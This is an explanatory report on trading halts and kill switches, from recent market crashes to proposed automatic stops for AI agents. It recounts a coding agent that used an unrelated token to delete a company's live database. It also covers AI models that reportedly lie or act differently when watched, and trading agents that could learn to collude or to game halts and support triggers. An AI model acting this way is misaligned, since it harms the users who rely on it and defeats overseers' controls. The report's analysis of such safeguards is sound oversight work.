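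The KOSPI opened 5.59 percent down on 15 October, as 윤 (2026) reported in *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'*. It took more than three and a half hours to fall another 2.4 percentage points, so anyone watching had plenty of time to think before the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes.

A halt cannot undo news of this kind, and prices moved differently after each one. On 28 July the index went on to close down 10.84 percent, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026), and the exchange had to halt trading again the next day. The index closed down 5.98 percent on that second day and 7.57 percent on 15 October. On 6 November the program-trading brake took effect at about 9:34, roughly a minute after the reopening auction was due to end. 이 (2026) reported in *코스피, 서킷브레이커 발동 후 5100선 회복…코스닥도 낙폭 축소* that the index was still down 7.8 percent at 9:48 but had recovered some of its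 loss by early afternoon. These few days are not enough to show whether the halts helped.

The thresholds also suit the market poorly, because a sharp fall in two companies' shares can halt trading in all the others. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two big chipmakers, still made up about 46 percent of the KOSPI's value on 6 November, even after their shares had plunged, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026). On 15 October, Samsung fell 9.5 percent and SK Hynix 11 percent, while several drug companies ended the day higher, though the exchange had halted their shares too.

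Large moves had also become common. In the first half of 2026, the index's daily high and low were an average of 3.3 percent apart. The exchange briefly switched individual shares to an auction a record 29,357 times in those six months, according to Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). By 29 July it had paused program trading 43 times that year, 23 times for falls and 20 for rises, including on 14 of July's first 20 trading days. A limit triggered on most days mainly measures how volatile the market is. New York's restrictions on index arbitrage were also being triggered this often by 1997.

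### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made an error that automatic limits should easily have caught. It was a public holiday in Britain, but other European markets were open. The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than any European company was worth at the time.

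The FCA and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, published their findings in May 2024.

| Part of the order | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
| Passed to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

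Citigroup had hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss. Hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but none rejected it as a whole. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling down.

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which saved Citigroup from a much larger loss. The trader took about a quarter of an hour to cancel the order, and by then the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of it. Those sales were still 24 times what the trader had intended. Several European share indexes dropped for a few minutes, Sweden's by about 8 percent at its worst, and Citigroup lost about $48 million. The bank's monitoring raised alerts, but staff were too slow to pass them on.

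The two regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company £61.6 million. The case is in some ways more worrying than Knight's, because Citigroup had limits, they were connected, and some of them worked. A single hard limit of, say, $1 billion on any basket would have stopped the entire order while still allowing the intended trade. A warning adds little protection if people are used to clicking it away, and 711 warnings at once are harder to take in than a single warning that the order is 7,700 times too large.

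### The price bands that were wrong

On 3 June 2024, a fault in the safety mechanism itself paused trading in up to 40 securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges, although nothing was wrong with the companies. After a software update, one of the two central processors that calculate limit-up/limit-down bands had published incorrect bands.

The best-known company affected was Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, whose Class A shares had closed at about $627,000 the previous Friday. At around 9:50 a.m. some traded at $185.10, a fall of 99.97 percent. Correct price bands would have prevented those trades. The exchange later cancelled the trades from that minute at or below $603,718.30.

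The pause that followed lasted well over an hour and did more damage than the bad trades. Some investors saw $185.10 on their screens and sent market orders to buy, hoping to get the shares at that price. Few people were selling. Trading reopened at $648,000, and within two minutes the price reached almost $742,000. The exchange refused to cancel those purchases. Interactive Brokers, whose customers had sent many of the orders, lost about $48 million by covering much of their loss.

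Most false trips in US shares have cost little, like the five-minute halt in Nucor in 2010. This one was expensive because the mechanism also displayed a false price to the public, then gave people time to act on it. It affected every exchange at once because they all take their price bands from the same processor.

### A fast market with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly after US share trading ended for the weekend, President Trump announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell to about $105,000, from about $122,000 earlier in the day. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

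Much of the selling was automatic. A trader on these exchanges can put up $1,000 and hold $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point. Those sales push the price down further, which triggers the sale of other traders' positions. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders that were closed this way within a day. The real total was probably higher, because some exchanges publish only part of their data.

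The chain resembles the stop-loss orders that set off Stop Logic in 2010, except that nothing interrupted it across the whole market. Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so it closed positions that would have stayed open on another exchange. It later paid about $283 million in compensation.

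Some exchanges had a different emergency measure. When they could not sell a losing position at an acceptable price, their programs forcibly closed the positions of traders on the winning side. This protected the exchanges from bad debts, but a trader who had bet on a fall to protect other holdings could lose that protection in the middle of the crash.

A short pause on every exchange would probably have helped, since buyers returned and bitcoin recovered part of its loss within hours. A pause on only one exchange might have made things worse by sending sellers to the others, as happened with some New York shares in 2010. Crypto traders also borrow far more than most shareholders do, and a market with so much debt would be fragile even with a good circuit breaker, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how useful a halt would have been.

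### What applies at night

US share trading is moving towards the same hours. The overnight sessions that major exchanges planned to open on 6 December 2026 have weaker automatic stops than the daytime market.

| Stop | During the day | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | After falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent | None under the 2012 rule |
| Price bands for single shares | Move with the price, and lead to an automatic pause | Fixed for the night and at least 20 percent wide on each side, with no automatic pause |
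| S&P 500 futures | Halt when shares halt | Cannot trade more than 7 percent from the reference price, with a further limit of 3.5 percent that moves with the market |

The market-wide halt does not apply before 9:30 a.m., when the processor starts checking the S&P 500. The limits on futures date from October 2020, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) replaced the 5 percent limit that futures prices had reached before three of the March 2020 halts. CME's Stop Logic mechanism also works at night.

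Suppose news at 2 a.m. makes investors want to pay 10 percent less for US shares. Futures would stop falling at 7 percent down, but shares could keep falling towards the edge of their much wider bands. Traders would lose the futures price as a guide when they have the fewest others, much as sterling traders did in October 2016. If investors had not changed their minds by morning, the S&P 500 would open below its first threshold and the whole market would halt within seconds, as it did on 16 March 2020.

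Until then, any halt in a single share would depend on officials at the listing exchange. In March 2020, staff in Chicago needed about a minute to stop futures trading, even though it was the middle of the working day, a conference call was already open and everyone expected the halt. An official who has to notice a problem alone at 3 a.m. will probably take longer.

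## Halts and kill switches for AI agents that trade, 2024 to 2026

The programs behind the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's losses followed fixed rules. An AI agent acts over many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. If a firm gives an agent money and a goal, such as beating a share index, the agent chooses what to read, what to buy and when to sell, and the firm cannot list those choices in advance.

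Few agents trade yet, so most of the evidence on whether existing stops would work for them comes from theory and simulated markets.

### How far AI agents trade in 2026

Some of the best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England conducted with the FCA. AI adoption stood at 86 percent, but firms made little use of AI for autonomous trading, as Jakubowski reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the survey's figures on how much freedom firms allow their agents.

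| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80 percent |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46 percent |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22 percent |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2 percent |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a firm can use several kinds of agent. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 percent is about two firms. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own. Traders told Risk.net the same month that agentic trading was a long way off.

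The sceptics are right about the present. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. But the survey covers only regulated firms, not customers who connect their own agents to their accounts. Some institutions have already restricted such access.

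Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that this could change quickly. She noted that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. US exchanges took 35 months after the Flash Crash to start limit-up/limit-down. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow more than 400-fold in that time. Trading is not software work, and a firm may distrust even a capable agent, but regulators who wait for agents to become common could easily start too late.

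### What could differ when agents place the orders

Language models are too slow to win trading races that last microseconds. In the simulated test cited earlier, an agent took about a second per decision. At that speed, it could make about 15 decisions while a share waits at the edge of its price band and 300 during the five-minute pause that may follow. Existing pauses are therefore long enough for an agent to search for news and reconsider, but if many agents run on the same model, they may all reach the same conclusion.

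Suppose 90 funds each have a 10 percent chance of deciding to sell after a certain piece of news. On average, nine will sell. If the funds decide independently, more than 15 will rarely sell, and 30 or more practically never will. Now suppose the funds are split evenly among three models, and that funds with the same model always make the same choice, independently of funds with other models. The average is still nine, but there is a 27 percent chance that at least 30 funds sell at once, and a one in a thousand chance that all 90 do. Real funds would fall between these two cases, since they give their agents different instructions, data and holdings.

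The British survey suggests that firms share suppliers. Outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of their cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. One faulty update at a shared supplier could disrupt many firms at once, as an update at a single price processor did on US exchanges in June 2024, though renting computers from the same company does not make two funds trade alike.

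Evidence on whether language models follow the crowd is mixed. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and copied other traders less than people had. When explicitly instructed to maximize profit, however, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable. The experiments tested whether agents copy one another, but funds using the same model could still sell together without watching each other.

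Agents could also all stop trading at the same time, as many firms' programs did during the Flash Crash. This might happen if agents built on similar models all classified a market as too unusual to trade in, even if their owners had set no common limit and no agent had malfunctioned.

Another difference is that people may not be able to tell why an agent acted. Regulation Tomorrow (2024), summarizing an earlier speech by Hall, mentions a well-known case in which a neural network mistook a panda for a gibbon. Researchers caused the error by adding a pattern to the photograph that was too faint for a person to notice. A trading model could likewise respond to patterns in market data that people would not notice.

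Language models can at least write down their reasons, but people can't read them fast enough. An agent that makes one decision a second and explains each in 100 words writes 6,000 words a minute, while a person reads perhaps 250. The explanations may also be wrong. Answering questions after the June speech, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*.

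### Breeden on stops for the whole market

The Bank of England's public position changed during 2026. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was already simulating AI risks, with a focus on herding. On 30 June, Breeden told a central banking conference in Portugal that the existing rules might not be enough. Seers (2026) reported that this followed years of insistence that they were enough.

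Breeden said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Citigroup's error in 2022 supports the second point, since the trader dismissed 711 warnings without reading most of them. Requiring approval for each of an agent's trades would produce far more prompts, which would probably get less attention. Breeden still wanted a person to be responsible for the model. That person could set the agent's limits in advance and decide when it may restart, neither of which requires machine speed.

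The most important passage for halts comes in a list of questions for research. With the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, the Bank is using simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. In this work, called Project Logos, agents based on language models act as portfolio managers. Breeden said it could also explore:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
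- whether developers could build public policy aims into the agents' goals
- whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown

A market-wide stop was therefore still under study. Breeden did not propose a threshold, say who would operate the stop, or specify whether it would halt everyone or cut off only the AI models. This invented order book shows how much that last choice matters.

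| | AI agents | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that buyers want | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares that sellers offer | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

A kill switch that removes only AI agents can create a shortage of buyers. Suppose buyers initially want twice as many shares as sellers offer, but once the agents are removed, the remaining buyers want only 3,000 shares and the remaining sellers offer 4,000. A halt for everyone would stop both sides and could end with an auction, as Stop Logic did in 2010. Cutting off only the AI agents makes sense if they are doing most of the selling, but whoever operates the switch would have to know that at the time.

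Choosing a trigger is also difficult. The regulators needed 21 weeks to explain the Flash Crash, so a stop that waited for evidence of a faulty AI model would come far too late. The trigger would have to be something a computer can measure at once, such as price, volume or the number of firms selling the same thing, and it would sometimes stop sound models along with faulty ones.

### Hall on what agents might learn

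*Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024) discussed "deep trading agents", strategies based on neural networks that act partly on their own and that human traders only partly understand. One danger was that these agents would make markets less resilient and more correlated. Another, according to *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024), was that a network might learn to profit from making a shock worse.

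An AI agent whose only goal is profit could learn to trigger other investors' stop-loss orders. In a hypothetical market where the agent is practicing, many investors have placed these orders at $95, and bad news has lowered the price to $96. If the agent sells borrowed shares now, it may push the price to $95, trigger the orders, and buy the shares back at $90 after the added selling lowers the price further. Nobody has to program this strategy, because the agent can try it once, make money and learn to do it again. A halt could limit the fall, but the agent could also learn where the halt begins and take its profit just before then.

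In 2024, Hall mostly proposed controls within the trading firm. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reported Hall's view that trading algorithms should have internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that the manager in charge should answer for what they do. These controls suit a single agent that loses money or breaks a limit, but they are much less useful against one that makes money by harming the market, because its owner sees only a successful strategy.

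On 11 November 2026, Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a quantitative finance workshop published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Collusion is the hardest of the three to address with trading halts.

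### How trading programs can learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji, tests whether trading programs can learn to collude. In the simulated market, a few speculators have some information about an asset's value, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, each of which tries different amounts of buying and selling, records the profit, and gradually favors what worked. They cannot send each other messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

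The programs nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and so made higher profits. In a simplified example, a share trades at $100, but two agents know it is worth $103. Every 10,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the agents do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 10,000 each | $102.00 | $10,000 each |
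| Both hold back | 7,500 each | $101.50 | $11,250 each |
| Only one holds back | 7,500 and 11,250 | $101.88 | $8,438 and $12,656 |

Each agent could earn an extra $1,406 once by buying more while the other holds back. But the higher price would reveal the extra buying. If the other agent responds by competing for the next two rounds, the agent that bought more loses $1,250 in each and ends up worse off. An agent can learn this response from prices alone, without seeing its rival's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call it a price-trigger strategy.

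That strategy needs fairly quiet prices, because otherwise an agent cannot tell a rival's buying from random price movements. In noisier markets the programs reached a similar result through a cruder process that the researchers call artificial stupidity. An agent trades aggressively, loses money through bad luck and records the strategy as a poor one. It then rarely tries the strategy again and never learns that it is profitable on average. Because the programs all learn in the same way, they all become too cautious.

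A price threshold would not detect either kind of collusion. In the example, the colluding agents move the price by 1.5 percent and the competing agents by 2 percent, so collusion makes a halt slightly less likely. Collusion makes prices reflect less of what informed traders know, and it reduces liquidity. A later wave of selling could then move the price further and trigger a halt, but the halt would not address the collusion that reduced liquidity. A kill switch would work only if someone had already identified the colluding agents. Regulators would have a better chance of finding them by comparing firms' trading records over months, or by testing agents against each other before firms use them.

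The simulations show that such collusion is possible, but they don't show that it will happen. The programs were much simpler than language models and were trained over a very large number of rounds in a market with fixed rules. Real markets change constantly, and a newcomer can make money by competing with the colluding agents. The finding is still awkward for regulators because laws against collusion generally require an agreement, and these programs never made one.

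### Support that starts automatically

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada are more concerned with a general run for cash than with a single share. In essays published in 2024, they argued that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. When a shock arrives, a bank or fund can either ride it out or sell and withdraw its money before others do. AI systems would help each institution decide faster. If all the institutions conclude that a crisis is coming, the first to sell and withdraw lose the least.

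Central banks usually respond to a crisis by calling a meeting, deciding what to offer and announcing it. In September 2022, the Bank of England started buying government bonds five days after a budget announcement set off a spiral of forced selling by British pension funds. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to prepare facilities with rules fixed in advance, which would supply support as soon as stress reached a set level. They also suggest that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them to private firms' systems to learn how those would react.

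Support of this kind could prevent a run as well as end one. Suppose an AI system manages $100 lent to a fund. Withdrawing now returns $100. Leaving the money in returns $102 if other lenders stay and $80 if they run. A system that maximizes the expected return should withdraw once it puts the chance of a run above 9 percent. If a central bank's promise guarantees it at least $95, it should withdraw only if it puts that chance above 29 percent. If the promise covers the full $100, it has no reason to withdraw.

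A credible promise of support therefore works against the magnet effect, because a trader who expects a large buyer at the threshold has a reason to wait. But institutions that know they will get help have less reason to hold cash of their own, and an agent that knows the trigger might learn to push the market towards it and sell to the central bank. A committee can refuse to help in such a case, but a fixed rule cannot unless its designers anticipated the trick.

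The International Monetary Fund gave more conventional advice. A chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 recommended that authorities and trading venues decide whether to add or change volatility responses, including circuit breakers and margin (the cash that traders must set aside against losses), in case AI-driven trading causes a flash crash. The chapter also observed that since modern language models appeared in 2017, the movement of US share prices 15 seconds after the release of Federal Reserve meeting minutes has become a better guide to the prices' lasting direction. The minutes are too long for a person to read in seconds, so the change fits faster machine reading, though other changes in trading could also explain it.

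A recalibrated halt is enough if willing buyers exist and need a few minutes to arrive. Automatic support provides money when everyone needs cash and nobody wants to buy. Because a halt can also give a committee time to meet, the case for automatic support is strongest where no common halt exists, as in currencies, most bond trading and bank deposits. Since January 2025 the Bank of England has had a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers when the market for British government bonds breaks down, but it is not automatic, because officials decide when to open it.

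### What regulators have adopted

No major regulator appears to have adopted a halt specifically for AI agents. The new measures mostly concern what firms must know about their agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A month earlier, the regulator announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, the authority that people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, on subjects such as testing and incident management.

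| Measure | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits, kill functions and price-based halts | In force, including for orders from AI agents |
| FCA's expectations for agentic AI | Published |
| Financial Stability Board's 12 practices | Guidance, not binding |
| FCA's framework for agentic finance | Planned |
| Market-wide stops for faulty AI models | Under study at the Bank of England |
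| Halts recalibrated for AI trading | Recommended by the International Monetary Fund |
| Support that starts automatically | Proposed by Danielsson and Uthemann |

A kill switch depends on rules on identity because its operator has to know which program to stop, and Knight's staff could not tell. An exchange that wanted to stop one faulty model used by 40 firms would need to know which orders came from it. European rules already require a firm to identify the algorithm behind each order, but two firms can use the same model under different labels.

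Sceptics can reasonably argue that much of this is unnecessary, because existing price bands, market-wide halts and pre-trade limits work the same way whether a person, a fixed program or an agent sent the orders. A firm with properly connected limits probably needs no new kind of stop for a single runaway agent trading US shares during the day.

The argument is weaker when many agents each stay within their own limits and sell the same thing, particularly at night or in a market with no common halt. Each firm's controls would show an ordinary sale, much as the Chicago exchange's checks passed every small order from the sell program in 2010. Someone would have to add up the selling across firms in real time. US investigators could not do that quickly even after the Flash Crash, and Breeden, in her speech, treats the ability to observe and contain agents' combined behavior as something central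 banks still have to build.

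## Automatic stops for AI agents outside markets, 2014 to 2026

Most AI agents do work unrelated to trading, such as writing software, answering customers, booking travel and processing documents, with no exchange between them and what they act on. The idea of stopping them automatically still owes a lot to markets, especially the Flash Crash.

### The argument from the Flash Crash

Nick Bostrom discussed the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. He noted that simple programs can interact in unexpected ways. A program will also keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the sell program did when heavy trading no longer meant that buyers were plentiful. But automation also helped end the crash, because the exchange had already installed Stop Logic, which ran without human intervention. Bostrom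 argued that very capable AI would likewise need automatic safety functions installed in advance, because people could not supervise it quickly enough.

Speed alone is a strong reason to install stops in advance. Whether a stop ends the danger depends on what happens while it lasts. The five-second pause in Chicago helped only because some investors still wanted to buy. The exchange had built Stop Logic for a danger it already knew, chains of stop-loss orders, although Bostrom described it as reacting to prices that had moved too far. People designing a stop for a new kind of AI don't have that knowledge and must guess how the AI will fail.

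Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised a different objection in Foreign Policy (2018). Scharre wrote that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such fail-safes, so a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash. Scharre later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people cannot intervene within milliseconds.

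Opposing armies have no shared authority like an exchange, which stops buyers and sellers at the same moment, so neither gains from the other's pause. If only one army's systems pause, the other army can use the time to attack. Even a government that would like an automatic pause therefore has a reason not to install one.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful and suggests the single-share halts of 2010 as a model for military AI. The idea works best for mistakes inside one army, which can make a system that recommends attacks wait for a commander without any enemy's agreement. Rivals have also agreed on rules without a higher authority, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 to avoid incidents at sea. But naval officers applied those rules at human speed, and each side could see whether the other kept them. Rivals could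 not easily check for a pause of a few seconds inside each other's software.

Courts and regulators have more power over the companies that run civilian agents than over armies, but no court or regulator can pause all of those agents at once.

### Limits on spending, speed and access

The simplest automatic stops are caps. Companies that rent out AI models commonly limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and many agent programs stop after a set number of steps. These caps may exist mainly to protect a server or a budget, but they also limit the damage when an agent repeats a mistake.

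An agent that buys office supplies might be limited to spending $500 a day, making 20 purchases an hour and using only approved suppliers. If a fault makes it repeat a $40 order every second, the spending cap stops it after 12 orders, at $480. Without that cap, the hourly limit would stop it after 20 orders. If the agent instead buys one useless item for $450 from an approved supplier, none of the three limits stops the purchase.

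*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) contains the fullest catalogue of such controls. Gradient Institute prepared it for the Australian government. It sorts agents by the degree of common control over them, because that determines who can stop them.

| Who governs the agents | Who can stop them | Automatic controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | That organization | Caps on the number of agents, their requests and their use of resources; a time limit after which an agent shuts down |
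| Several organizations with shared rules | Each organization, and whoever runs the shared system | Limits that slow agents before pausing everyone; compulsory delays between a decision and its effect |
| Nobody in common | Each organization, for its own agents only | Hard limits on each agent's rate of action, total use of resources and use of tools |

An agent can be hard to stop, even inside one organization. It can start other agents to do parts of its job, and those may keep running after it shuts down. Reid and colleagues therefore want a shutdown signal to reach every agent in the chain. They also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner mistakenly sets its spending limit at $20,000, then lowers it to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The system would block the purchase if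 it checked the limit at the moment of purchase, as pre-trade checks do in markets.

Many of the shared controls are still plans. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, and gave narrow tasks to agents that dealt with outsiders. The case for circuit breakers on agents rests largely on the analogy with markets, and according to the catalogue, the thresholds are difficult to set.

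The largest gap is the lack of a common halt across platforms. If a harmful instruction spreads through a public directory of software tools, agents at dozens of unconnected companies may pick it up, and no single operator can halt them all. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan a common halt. The legal protection for an operator that interrupts other people's business was also unclear, whereas exchanges settled this question in their rules long ago.

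### A database deleted in nine seconds

Companies rarely publish their agents' failures, and the cases that become public tend to be dramatic. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost a database in one such case, and there are first-hand accounts from both sides. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's timeline. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data.

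A coding agent made by Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

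| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume with one command, in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | The founder alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and rental firms have no record of their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data |
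| Within days | Railway recovers the data and changes its system |

The date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* called the result a 30-hour outage, which is slightly misleading. By the time Crane published the timeline, PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in its records.

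The agent had done all the damage before anyone noticed, so nobody stopped it. Caps on speed or spending would not have helped, because it sent a single command and deleting data costs nothing. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but nothing enforces instructions of that kind.

Narrower access would have prevented the loss. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds but concedes that the broadest was the easiest to create. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, but they agree that the token was valid, that one command was enough to delete the data, and that nothing delayed the deletion.

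A delay before deletion would have saved the data, even with the wrong token. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but it carried out commands sent by programs at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of command 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee confirmed that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Like Knight's unconnected account limit, the delay did not cover the route the program took.

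Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a one-hour delay would have been enough. Delays suit deletions particularly well because storing unwanted data for two more days costs little.

### Stops that hit the wrong target

Railway also had two false trips in 2026, one from its own automatic stop and one from a supplier's. Neither stop was aimed at AI agents, but a stop for agents would work in much the same way, by suspending programs or accounts without waiting for a person.

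*Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes a rule meant to pause fraudulent programs on Railway's servers. Engineers tested the rule, then ran it on live data without letting it act, and it appeared to identify the right programs. When they fully enabled it on 11 February, it shut down legitimate programs, including customers' databases.

On 19 May, an automatic action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account along with many others (Khanduri and De Arkland, *Incident Report*, 2026).

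| Time after the stop began | Railway's fraud rule | Google Cloud's suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | 14 minutes | Within minutes |
| Staff reverse the decision | 23 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Services are back | Almost 4 hours | About 8 hours |
| Share of Railway's services affected | About 3 percent | All of them at the worst point |

The nine-minute figure could be too low, because Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20 but list the first failures at 22:10. Either way, people corrected the decision quickly but needed hours to restart what it had stopped.

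Google's disks, servers and networks each had to recover separately. Railway's servers at other companies kept running, but customers lost contact with them after about an hour because the system that tracked the servers' locations was at Google. The false trip also led to an automatic stop at another company. When services returned, they sent so many requests to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that GitHub's automatic limit blocked some logins.

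Google had not publicly explained why it suspended Railway's account, according to InfoQ (2026). US exchanges publish their thresholds, so a trader can prepare for a halt and dispute a bad one. Railway's only option was to reduce its dependence on Google, and it decided to do so.

### A hundred false stops a day

Even a very accurate stop produces many false trips if agents act often enough. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and its automatic stop trips on one harmless action in every 100,000. That makes 100 false trips a day, or about one every 14 minutes. If a person needs half an hour to check each one, the company needs six or seven people checking them full time.

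The harm also depends on how many agents each stop pauses. The others carry on if a stop pauses a single agent for ten minutes. If it pauses every agent, the whole system runs for about 14 minutes at a time and then stops for ten, so it is idle for around 40 percent of the day.

The company could loosen the threshold, but would then miss more real faults. Suppose ten real faults occur each day, a false stop costs $1,000 in lost work, and a missed fault costs $20,000. For simplicity, the table ignores the cost of justified stops.

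| Threshold | False stops | Faults caught | Faults missed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: one false trip per 100,000 actions | 100 | 9 | 1 | $120,000 |
| Loose: one false trip per million actions | 10 | 6 | 4 | $90,000 |

The loose threshold is cheaper, although it misses four times as many faults. The tight one would be cheaper only if a missed fault cost more than $30,000. The tight threshold also carries a risk that the table doesn't include. Only 9 of its 109 stops are justified, so the people who check them may start restarting agents without looking closely, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings.

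Defenders of automatic stops can reply that a stop does not have to be complete. Reid and colleagues describe circuit breakers that first limit how fast agents can act and pause everything only in worse cases. US price bands already work somewhat like this, since most limit states end without a pause.

Suppose an unnecessary slowdown costs $100 instead of $1,000, but a real fault does $2,000 of damage before a person steps in.

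| Threshold | Daily cost with full stops | Daily cost with slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Loose | $90,000 | $93,000 |

A tight threshold is much better when tripping it only slows the agent, because false trips then do little harm. This argument is convincing when harm builds up over many actions, as Knight Capital's losses did. It fails for an agent that can delete a database with one command, since slowing its later commands would not prevent the loss. That kind of action needs a check or a delay before it takes effect.

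### What a stop needs in order to work

Six conditions help trading halts work in US shares. The warning sign is a price, which computers can read within seconds. Every order reaches the market through a system that can block it, and all the exchanges obey the same halt. A share can safely go untraded for 15 minutes. Exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades, and people are at their desks to use the pause. The sterling market lacked several of these conditions in 2016.

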